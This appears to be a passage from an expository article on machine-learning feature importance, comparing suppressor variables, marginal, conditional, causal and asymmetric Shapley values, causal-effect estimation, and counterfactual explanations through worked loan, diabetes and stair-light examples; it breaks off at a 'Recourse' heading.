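The model uses x₂ to make predictions that are always right, even though x₂ is independent of the target. A feature like x₂ is called a *suppressor* because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure changes with age. A model can then predict the disease better by adjusting each patient's blood pressure for age, which makes age a suppressor.

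To get exact scores, let the noise be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Here are the Shapley values for two cases in which the signal is 1:

| Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Marginal scores (x₁, x₂) | Conditional scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the first case, x₁ = 2 is possible only if the signal and the noise are both 1. The first sensor alone determines the signal, so conditional Shapley values give it all the credit. In the second case, x₁ = 0 leaves the signal uncertain until we see x₂. Each sensor is useless without the other, so conditional Shapley values split the credit between them. The marginal scores give all the credit to x₂ in this case, because x₁ equals its average.

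Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores for a more general version with normally distributed noise, and found that most popular methods credit the suppressor. In the two-sensor example, the methods give x₂ the following results:

| Method | Result for x₂ |
|---|---|
| Weight, or slope of the output | −1 |
| Partial dependence | a line with slope −1 |
| Permutation importance | mean squared error rises from 0 to 2 |
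| Marginal Shapley value | 1 or −1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0, 1/2 or −1/2 |
| Covariance between feature and output | 0 |
| Average output at each value of the feature | flat at 0 |

LIME and integrated gradients also assign importance to the suppressor. LIME fits a simple model to the output around one case, while integrated gradients averages the slope of the output between a baseline and the case. Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with a different decision, change x₂ as well as x₁.

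The last two rows of the table satisfy the association requirement. Haufe and colleagues call the covariance method Pattern, and others call the curve in the last row an M-plot. A third method, FIRM, takes the standard deviation of that curve, so it also gives x₂ a score of 0. All three use the data to relate one feature at a time to the output. Wilming and colleagues found that a Shapley value based on the share of variance explained gives x₂ a score of 0 when it uses a single fitted model, but not when a new model is trained for each subset of features. With retraining, x₁ alone explains half the variance of y, x₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it, so x₂ gets (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4.

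The conditional Shapley value fails the requirement even though it accounts for dependence between features. It credits x₂ because x₂ becomes informative about the target once we know x₁. The failure can't come from explaining the output instead of the target, because the two are identical in this example.

#### Why weights don't show association

A model's weights alone can't show whether a feature is associated with the target. Suppose another model also computes x₁ − x₂, but x₁ is a household's income, x₂ is its spending, the two are independent, and the target is what the household saves. Spending, unlike the noise sensor, is then associated with the target. The formula and weights are the same as in the sensor example, so any score computed from the formula alone must be the same for spending and the noise sensor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even the simplest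 model's weights in this way without knowing how its training data arose.

The size of a weight is no more informative. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the weights 1 and −1 suggest equal contributions, even though the second feature carries only noise. If the second sensor recorded the noise at half strength, the best model would be x₁ − 2x₂, and the suppressor would have the larger weight.

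In an audit, a nonzero weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features, such as test scores, so that its output no longer varies with the attribute. *Feature salience* (2026) raises the same problem for watermarks in images, where attributions alone can't distinguish a suppressor from a cue that the model has wrongly learned to rely on.

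Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common in real datasets. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), was more cautious, saying that suppressors' effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields. Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. This limits the requirement, which allows any score for a suppressor with even a tiny association. They acknowledge that the correct score in such a case is unclear.

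### Features that are informative only together

The suppressor shows that "associated with the target" can mean two things. Raskutti and colleagues separate them by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense:

$$\text{marginally irrelevant: } Y \perp X_j \qquad\qquad \text{conditionally irrelevant: } Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features. A marginal association is one we can find by looking at the feature on its own. (Marginal Shapley values are a separate idea.) A conditional association is one that remains, or appears, once we know the other features. The suppressor has only a conditional association with its target. Education has only a marginal association with the loan model's output, because it adds no information about that output once we know the income.

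The requirement of Haufe and colleagues concerns marginal association. XOR ("exclusive or"), which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is a good test for it. Many stair lights work this way, with one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and flipping either switch always changes the light.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the positions of the two switches, each independently 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and let y = x₁ XOR x₂ indicate whether the light is on. If we know only the position of the first switch, the light is on with probability 1/2, whether that switch is up or down. The same holds for the second switch, so each feature on its own is independent of the target, even though the two together determine it.

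A model that computes XOR exactly outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. For this input, the value function is 1/2 when we know at most one feature and 1 when we know both. Each feature adds 0 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. Marginal and conditional Shapley values agree here because the features are independent.

Under the association requirement, both switches would have to score 0. But Shapley values must add up to 1/2, the difference between the output and its average, so no method can satisfy both conditions here. In the sensor example, a method could give all the credit to x₁, but neither switch has a marginal association that would justify a nonzero score.

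The switches aren't suppressors either, since there is no noise to remove and neither switch is informative alone. The requirement therefore excludes more than the cases that motivated it. Raskutti and colleagues point out that even when features are independent, a feature with no marginal association with the target can still have a conditional one. To rule that out, we would also have to assume there are no interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

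This result also depends on how often each switch is up. Suppose the second switch is up 60% of the time and the first is still up half the time. The light is then on with probability 0.6 when the first switch is down and 0.4 when it is up, so the first switch is now associated with the light and may receive credit. Although the two switches play the same role in the circuit, the second still has no association with the light, because its association depends on how often the first is up, which hasn't changed.

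*Scrutinizing XAI* replies that features with only a conditional association can be of little interest in practice and need a different interpretation. This is convincing for age in the blood pressure example, if a doctor wants to know which measurements point to the disease, but much less convincing for the stair light. The reply also conflicts with one of the purposes that Haufe and colleagues list, discovering diseases that depend on an interaction between several unknown genetic factors. If two genes combined as in XOR, a method with the association property would give both a score of 0.

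Haufe and colleagues allow for other purposes. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature that the model uses, including suppressors. In the sensor example, deleting x₂ because it scored 0 would reduce the accuracy of the best possible model from 100% to 75%, since the model would have to guess in the half of cases where x₁ = 0. The requirement best suits readers who will take a high score as evidence that the feature, by itself, is related to the target.

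Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, go further and accept that looking at features one at a time isn't enough, because interactions can create information that no single feature contains. Their main example shows why they still don't want to credit suppressors. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 could come from a patient with diabetes who ate nothing or from a patient without diabetes who ate 100 grams. So among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, and carbohydrates get a negative conditional Shapley value when their intake is high.

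This inference from the glucose reading is correct, but a patient could take the score to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. To prevent this misreading, Martin and Haufe modify the Shapley value with a causal graph, which shows that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose and neither affects the other.

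## Importance as a causal effect in the world

Suppose the loan applicant learns that education has a conditional Shapley value of 1.2 and asks whether another degree would raise their score. They can't tell from this value, because it only reflects what the lender can infer from their education. They also can't find out by entering more years of education into the program, because the answer depends on causal effects outside it. For example, a real degree might also change their income.

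### Effects on the output and on the target

A change in the world can affect the model's output, the target or both. Suppose a credit model uses the number of payment reminders an applicant has received from other lenders. Missed payments cause reminders, so the number helps predict repayment. If those lenders stopped sending reminders, scores would rise, but nobody would become more likely to repay. A budgeting course could help people repay without changing any of the model's inputs, so their scores would stay the same.

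With X̃ⱼ again standing for the real feature, the two quantities are

$$E[f(X) \mid do(\tilde X_j = x)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[Y \mid do(\tilde X_j = x)]$$

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that causal Shapley values describe a feature's effects on the model's output, while do-Shapley values describe its effects on the target. An applicant who wants a loan needs to know the effects on the output, but an official who wants fewer defaults needs to know the effects on the target.

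### Two meanings of "interventional"

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, used the value function

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Janzing and colleagues wrote the same expression and derived the marginal Shapley value from it, but they disagree with Heskes and colleagues about what the intervention changes. Janzing and colleagues take it to change only the number entered into the program, so nothing about the applicant changes. Heskes and colleagues take it to change the real feature, along with whatever that feature causes.

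The expression do(education = 1) can mean setting the model's education input to 1 or actually giving people that education. Setting the input leaves the average score at 0. Giving people the education raises the average score to 2.4 if education raises income and nothing else connects the two, but leaves it at 0 if family background produces the whole correlation. The two meanings always agree if no feature causes another, because changing one feature in the world then doesn't change the others.

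"Interventional" came to mean intervening on a model's inputs rather than on features in the world, including in a version of SHAP for tree-based models, so Heskes and colleagues called their Shapley values "causal". Someone who chooses an "interventional" option to learn about real changes will get marginal Shapley values instead.

The argument for the second kind is that marginal values ignore root causes, such as a genetic marker, that act through other features. Heskes and colleagues also give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from season and temperature but in effect uses only temperature. Marginal values give the same explanation for two 13 °C days, one in autumn and one in winter, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Heskes and colleagues appeal to a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal.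 This is a good reason to mention the season to someone who wonders why rentals were high, but the identical explanations are more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses the season at all.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal Shapley values come with a useful breakdown. When we add a feature to those already set, the output can change in two ways. The *direct effect* is the change from giving the model the feature's new value while the remaining features keep their previous distribution. The *indirect effect* is the further change once the remaining features respond. If i is the feature we add, S the set of features already set and R the rest, then

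$$\text{direct} = E[f(x_i, x_S, X_R) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] - E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[f(X) \mid do(X_{S \cup i} = x_{S \cup i})] - E[f(x_i, x_S, X_R) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Here are the results for the loan applicant if education raises income:

| Order | Education, direct | Education, indirect | Income, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| education, then income | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
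| income, then education | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| average | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Education scores 1.2, all of it indirect, because the program ignores the education entry and uses only income, which education affects. The conditional Shapley values were also 1.2 for education and 1.8 for income, but this agreement depends on education causing income. If income pays for education instead, giving people more education doesn't change their incomes, so education scores 0 and income scores 3. The scores are also 0 and 3 if a common cause drives both. Marginal Shapley values include only direct effects, so they are 0 and 3 in every case.

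### Asymmetric Shapley values

Also in 2020, Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. They kept the conditional value function and changed the orders in which features enter. An ordinary Shapley value averages over all orders equally. An asymmetric one gives each order π a weight w(π), and the weights sum to 1:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[\,v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\,\bigr]$$

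where S with subscript π,i is the set of features that come before i. To favour root causes, we allow only the orders in which known causes precede their effects. If education raises income, education comes first and gets 2.4, and income gets the remaining 0.6.

The scores still sum to the total, but they no longer satisfy symmetry, the condition that equally informative features get equal scores. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and we might want to credit only the cause.

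Their method also works with partial knowledge of the causal order. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the ordinary value credits those features separately.

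Reversing the order lets us examine discrimination. Suppose a college is allowed to admit applicants at different rates for different departments but is not allowed to otherwise treat men and women differently. If department choice enters first, the score for gender measures only the influence that department choice doesn't account for.

This table compares the methods on the loan example, with education's score first and income's second:

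| Why the features are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| education raises income | 0, 3 | 1.2, 1.8 | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| income pays for education | 0, 3 | 1.2, 1.8 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| a common cause drives both | 0, 3 | 1.2, 1.8 | 1.2, 1.8 | 0, 3 |

The last row shows Heskes and colleagues' main objection. When two features share a common cause, neither precedes the other, so the asymmetric method gives the ordinary conditional scores, which credit education with an effect it doesn't have. They also show that asymmetric scores can jump for no good reason. In the stair-light example, each switch scores 1/4 when the light is on. If we declare that the first switch precedes the second, with a causal influence of strength zero, the scores become 0 and 1/2.

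Sun and colleagues object to both approaches. In half of the orders, the symmetric causal method sets income first and credits it with all 3 points, including any that come from the applicant's education. The asymmetric method avoids this, but a cause always enters before its effects and so gets no credit for interacting with them. Sun and colleagues instead assign credit to the arrows of the graph, then give each feature the total for its outgoing arrows. In the loan example, with education raising income, the arrow from education to income gets 2.4 and the arrow from income to the output gets 0.6. The asymmetric method gives education and income the same scores, because the model contains no interaction that would make the two methods differ.

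### Shares of credit and sizes of effects

None of this shows the applicant how much a change would achieve. If education raises income, moving someone's education from 0 to 1 raises their score by 2.4 on average, which is twice education's causal Shapley value. Moving their income from 0 to 1 raises the score by 3, not by 1.8 or 0.6. These two effects add up to 5.4, so attribution scores that must sum to 3 can't match both. The total exceeds 3 because education acts through income, so the same 2.4 points appear in both effects.

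Sun and colleagues defend attribution as a separate task. Suppose that, on average, each extra unit of body-mass index raises a predicted risk of heart attack by 1 percentage point, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by 2. For someone with 5 more units and 2 fewer hours than a reference person, the average effects add up to 9 points. If the two factors reinforce each other, the prediction may rise by 11, and we can't work out how to divide the 11 from the average effects. A causal Shapley value can therefore be a reasonable way to divide credit for a result that has already occurred, but it is a poor way to predict what a change would do, which is what most people asking about causes want to know.

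### Breakfast and diabetes

The difference between output and target matters most when the target causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, measured glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. They assume that 15% of patients have diabetes and that breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25.

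Consider a patient who ate 100 grams and has a reading of 125. Breakfast explains 40 of those units, which leaves exactly the baseline of 85, so the best model puts the probability of diabetes at almost 0. Someone who saw only the reading would say 7%. The methods divide the difference between 0 and 15% as follows:

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | −0.04 | −0.11 |
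| Causal Shapley (effect on the output) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| do-Shapley (effect on the target) | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, breakfast first | 0 | −0.15 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.11 |

The causal Shapley value for breakfast is negative, even though a real change in breakfast has no effect on the average output. Eating more raises glucose, and the model subtracts exactly that rise, so breakfast contributes nothing when we set it before glucose. In the other order, we first force the glucose reading to 125 while breakfasts still vary as usual, which gives an average output of about 22%. Setting breakfast to 100 grams then lowers the output to 0. Breakfast's score is the average over the two orders, which is half of this drop. The score correctly describes how the model responds to its inputs, but like the conditional score, it is easy to misread as evidence that breakfast protects against diabetes.

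The remedy in cc-Shapley ("causal context Shapley") is to treat the feature we are scoring differently from the others. We observe the feature itself but intervene on its context, the set S of other features:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The cc-Shapley value averages this quantity over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 125, the reading no longer reflects breakfast or diabetes. Learning that the patient ate 100 grams at breakfast then leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%, so breakfast scores 0. Glucose keeps a score because it is informative whether or not we know the breakfast. The scores sum to −0.11 instead of −0.15, and Martin and Haufe accept that cc-Shapley values need not add up to the total.

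A more worrying case comes from simulated data in which a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and diabetes raises two measures of blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values made a high body-mass index look protective. The cc-Shapley values gave its effect the correct sign.

Even so, cc-Shapley doesn't measure a feature's effect on the target. In this example, glucose gets a nonzero score even though lowering glucose wouldn't cure diabetes. A doctor can use that score to make a diagnosis, but do-Shapley's scores of zero are more useful for choosing a treatment. cc-Shapley takes a lot of computation because it requires fitting two models for every combination of feature and context. It also assumes that each feature means the same thing in every case, which is usually untrue of a pixel.

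### Estimating effects directly

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, give up on dividing credit and estimate the size of each feature's effect on the target. They move a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, and measure the result in standard deviations of Y:

$$\tau_j = \frac{E[Y \mid do(X_j = +1)] - E[Y \mid do(X_j = -1)]}{\sigma_Y}$$

FADO is a neural network that estimates these effects from a table of data without a causal graph. It was trained on simulated tables from eleven families of causal models, for which the true effects could be calculated. Given a new table, it returns an estimate for every feature at once.

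They compared it with SHAP on five small causal patterns, averaging over 50 random versions of each. SHAP's scores, which explain a model trained on the same data, are rescaled here:

| Pattern | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause: X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Common cause: X ← Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Chain: X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
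| Chain: X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the target: Y → X | X | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Collider: X → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The two methods disagree in three places. At the start of a chain, SHAP gives almost nothing to a feature with a large effect, because the feature doesn't improve predictions once the model includes the middle variable. Education would be such a feature if it raised repayment by raising income. In the last two patterns, SHAP gives high scores to features that have no effect, as it would to payment reminders. FADO correctly gives features with no effect a score of zero, but it estimates the direct cause's effect at half its true size. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features but not for estimating effect sizes.

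On larger simulated tables with five features, linear relations and noise that was not normally distributed, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. FADO's correlation fell to 0.83 with hidden common causes and to 0.79 when the relations were linear and the noise was normal. The loan example is of this last kind, in which several graphs fit the data equally well. With enough data, FADO's answer approaches an average over those graphs, weighted by how common they were in its training simulations. If one graph implies that education has a large effect and another implies that it has none, the average may be a moderate effect that neither graph implies.

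Results on real data were more mixed. One test used a marketing experiment in which randomly chosen customers received an email. Flaxman and colleagues added a column to the data that was a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing that column can't affect the outcome, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. It estimated the email's effect at −0.01, whereas the experiment implied 0.22. SHAP also ranked the copied outcome first. In a physical test with lights and sensors, FADO gave its largest estimate to a passive infrared sensor that had no effect, although FADO's uncertainty measure flagged the problem.

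FADO did better on 124 randomised trials, where its estimated treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results. But this is weak evidence that it can separate causes from correlations. The trial results were differences between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups, so a method that only measured association could have reproduced them exactly.

### When a model's scores support a causal claim

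Under some conditions, we can learn about the world by changing a model's inputs. For example, Zhao and Hastie pointed out that partial dependence curves can be read causally. For the curve to show a feature's total effect on the target, the model must be accurate, the other features must account for every non-causal source of association between the feature and the target, and none of them may be an effect of the feature. Education fails the last condition if it raises income. Its partial dependence curve is flat because we hold income fixed, even though more education would increase repayment.

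Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove a related result about direct causes. For a feature that is either present or absent, they take the model's output with the feature present minus its output with the feature absent, and average this difference over the dataset. The average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the target, provided that:

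- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities of the target;
- the dataset includes every relevant variable;
- no feature is an effect of the target;
- two variables are independent in the data only where the causal graph implies it.

The payment reminders violate the third condition, and the stair light violates the fourth. Each switch directly controls the light, but flipping a switch up turns the light on half the time and off the other half, so the average difference is 0.

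The second condition is the hardest to meet. Cheng and colleagues show that if the dataset lacks a direct cause but includes one of its causes or effects, this stand-in gets a nonzero score, and some unrelated features may get one too. If the dataset contains no stand-in either, they don't consider a causal reading possible. Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem only identifies which features are direct causes, but an applicant deciding whether to study needs to know the total effect of studying, including any effect through income.

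Randomisation removes the need for most of these assumptions. Let Y_x be the value the target would take if we set X to x. When chance assigns X, the lemma of Raskutti and colleagues follows from a short chain of equalities:

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y_x \mid X = x) = P(Y_x) = P(Y \mid do(X = x))$$

The first step holds because the outcome observed in people who received x is their potential outcome under x. The second holds because x was assigned at random, independently of anyone's potential outcomes. So if a feature is randomised, its association with the target is evidence that it affects the target.

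This applies to the feature's own association with the target, not to every score computed from a model. Suppose a lottery awards scholarships, which improve repayment only by raising income. Scholarship holders will repay more often, which is a real effect. But a good model that also has income as an input will not use the scholarship, so the scholarship's permutation importance will be near zero. Raskutti and colleagues describe a similar choice in genetics, where switching off one gene can change another's activity directly or through other genes. They suggest that the direct effect is more relevant for choosing a drug target.

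### When the causal graph is unknown

Most of these methods need a causal graph, and Frye and colleagues observe that people almost never know the full graph behind a machine-learning dataset, which may have hundreds or thousands of features. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the graph from the data with the PC algorithm. The algorithm links every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that are independent once we know some of the others. It then looks for colliders, which leave a distinctive pattern of dependence, and uses them to work out the direction of some remaining links. A second algorithm estimates the effects under each remaining possible graph. Causal SHAP multiplies each feature's contribution by its share of the estimated effects on the target, then rescales the scores so that they sum to the total.

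In one simulation, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also made people drink more coffee, but coffee itself had no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered the correct causal graph, and Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. The 0 correctly reflects coffee's lack of effect on cancer, but it may misrepresent how the model uses coffee. Kernel SHAP treats the features as independent, so its high score suggests that the model was using coffee to make predictions. Causal SHAP gives 0 to any feature with no causal path to the target, however heavily the model relies on it, and its rescaling redistributes that feature's share among the others. An auditor checking whether a model relies on non-causal features would therefore miss that reliance in the Causal SHAP scores.

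On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP averaged 0.859 and 0.627, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best rival method scored within 0.001 of Causal SHAP on both datasets, far less than the variation between runs. The test also favors rankings that put predictive features first, so even a clear win wouldn't have shown that the causal scores were right.

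The graph itself may also be wrong. The PC algorithm assumes no hidden common causes. In tests by Flaxman and colleagues with five features, effects estimated from its graphs had correlations of only 0.41 to 0.48 with the true effects. The plain correlation between each feature and the target did better. Estimates from another method, LiNGAM, were nearly perfect when the relations were linear and the noise was not normal, as its theory requires, but their correlation with the true effects fell to 0.39 when the noise was normal.

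More data wouldn't determine how education affects the score in the loan example. Education and repayment are independent once we know income, so the PC algorithm would link education to income and income to repayment. If we specify that repayment comes last, the algorithm can determine the direction of the second link but not the first. Moving education from 0 to 1 therefore changes the score by 2.4 if education affects income, or by 0 if income affects education. This ambiguity remains even though the algorithm assumes no unmeasured common cause.

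Background knowledge can help more than a larger dataset. Cheng and colleagues need to know only whether each feature comes before the target. With 20 features, that takes 20 facts, which people who know the subject can often supply. Ordering every pair would take roughly 200. For the loan, suppose we know that every applicant finished their education before they started earning. Their income then can't have paid for their education, but family background may still explain some of the correlation between the two. Education's causal Shapley value is 1.2 if family background explains none of that correlation and 0 if it explains all of it. A lender who doesn't know the share can report that range.

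## Importance as counterfactual sensitivity of a single output

On the counterfactual reading, a feature matters if changing it would have changed this particular output, and it matters more if a smaller change would have been enough. Our applicant scored 3 and the lender approves anyone above 2, so the applicant might ask whether a lower income would have changed the decision, and how much lower it would have had to be. None of the scores so far shows how close the applicant came to losing the loan.

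The score is three times the income, so it falls to the bar of 2 when income falls from 1 to 2/3. The applicant would therefore have been refused the loan if their income had been a third of a standard deviation lower. No change to education alone would have had this effect, because the program ignores education. These facts help the applicant judge whether a mistake in their file matters. If the lender recorded their income a quarter of a standard deviation too high, their score is 0.75 too high, but the correct score of 2.25 would still have got them the loan.

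### Very small changes

For very small changes, the answer is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*. If we change each feature j by a small amount δⱼ, the output becomes

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\delta_j$$

In the loan model, the slope is 3 for income and 0 for education. Because the model is linear, the formula is exact for changes of any size, so we can also use it to find the change that flips the decision. The applicant is 1 point above the bar, so income would have to fall by 1/3 of a standard deviation to reach it.

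For a curved model, the slope describes only the effect of small changes around the case, and it can be zero even where a larger change would alter the output a lot. The approval decision is an extreme example, because it is either yes or no and changes only at the bar, so its slope is zero for everyone who isn't exactly there. A slope also depends on units. If one standard deviation of income is £20,000, the slope for income is 3 per standard deviation but 0.00015 per pound, so we have to put features on a common scale before we can rank them by slope.

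### The smallest change that flips a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed an automated decision about them. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them they would have got it with £45,000. Such a *counterfactual explanation* gives new values for one or more features that would have changed the model's output if all the other features had stayed the same. Ideally, it changes the values as little as possible. People could use it to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and the lender wouldn't have to reveal how the model works.

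To find a counterfactual x′ with the desired output y′, Wachter and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises distance from the original case. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less if the feature varies widely between people. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

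The idea comes from philosophy, where a counterfactual is often taken to describe the closest possible world in which something is different. Wachter and colleagues compare a model's output to a belief. Suppose someone trusts a person only because that person is a Capricorn. We can explain the trust by saying that it wouldn't exist if the person had a different star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. In the same way, a counterfactual explanation can be true of a model that is wrong about the world.

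The same search also finds adversarial perturbations, changes to an image that people barely notice but that make a classifier label it differently. Wachter and colleagues think this happens because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual should be realistic as well as close to the original, and that we can't yet rely on counterfactuals as explanations for images.

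### Many counterfactuals and many distances

One objection is that a decision usually has many counterfactuals. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features range from 0 to 1. When both features are 1, the sum is 0.55. Lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 flips the output, so neither feature is the only one that could have changed it.

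Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what those people can change. This helps an applicant who wants options, but someone who wants one importance score per feature still has to combine the counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues scored each feature by how often it changes across a set of counterfactuals. They generated one set with Wachter and colleagues' method and another with DiCE, a method that looks for counterfactuals that differ from one another. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the most important feature was the one LIME ranked 16th. The score therefore depends heavily on how we search for counterfactuals.

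The second objection is that "closest" depends on an arbitrary measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. Here are the answers for one student whose prediction was below average:

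| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| *Actual values* | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences in raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

When distance is measured in raw units, GPA seems to be what held the student back, although the suggested GPA is impossible on the usual four-point scale. With the last distance, only the exam score changes. GPA has a much smaller range than the exam score, so large changes in GPA look small until we rescale the features.

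We can avoid part of this problem by asking about one feature at a time. The smallest fall in income that would have turned our applicant's approval into a refusal is the same whether we measure it in pounds or in standard deviations. We need a distance only to compare changes in different features, and our purpose can guide which one we choose. An applicant planning their next application might measure distance by effort, while someone checking a file for mistakes might measure it by the typical size of a recording error. Wachter and colleagues present their distance as a first choice to refine for each task. The distance is part of the definition of a nearest counterfactual, just as the reference population is part of the definition of a marginal Shapley value.

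A counterfactual that changes a protected attribute is evidence that the decision depended on it, but whatever distance is used, a counterfactual that leaves the attribute unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the published sample changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, even though they came from the same network.

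### If the real feature had been different

These explanations hold the other features fixed, so education can never appear in one for our applicant. Suppose the applicant asks instead whether they would still have got the loan if they had left school earlier. If education raises income, they would have earned less, and we need to work out how much less for this particular person.

Pearl's method has three steps. Write the applicant's income as

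$$x_1 = 0.8\,x_2 + U$$

where U stands for everything besides education that affects income.

1. *Abduction:* infer U from what actually happened. The applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so U = 0.2.
2. *Action:* set education to a new value, e, and leave the equation for income unchanged.
3. *Prediction:* compute the result. Income becomes 0.8e + 0.2, so the score becomes 2.4e + 0.6.

This score falls to 2 when e = 7/12, so education would have had to be 5/12 of a standard deviation lower. If education doesn't affect income, no change to education would have made the applicant lose the loan.

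An intervention on the whole population gives a different result. If we set everyone's education to 7/12, the average score would be 1.4 and about 37% of people would get a loan. Our applicant would score 2, because they earn more than most people with their education and we assume they would keep this advantage.

The second applicant from the discussion of conditional Shapley values has the same income but an education of −1. For them, U is 1.8, and education would again have had to be 5/12 lower. The two applicants had opposite conditional Shapley values for education, but a given fall in education would have lowered both incomes by the same amount.

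The three steps require more than a causal graph. We need the equation for income, and we have to assume that U would have been the same with less education. If the applicant has a talent that raises income only in graduate jobs, a smaller fall in education might have lost them the loan. No experiment can settle this, because we can't observe the same person both with and without the extra education. The observed features often don't determine U exactly. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over the background factors, as *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) describes, and the answer is a probability that the decision would have changed.

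#### Recourse

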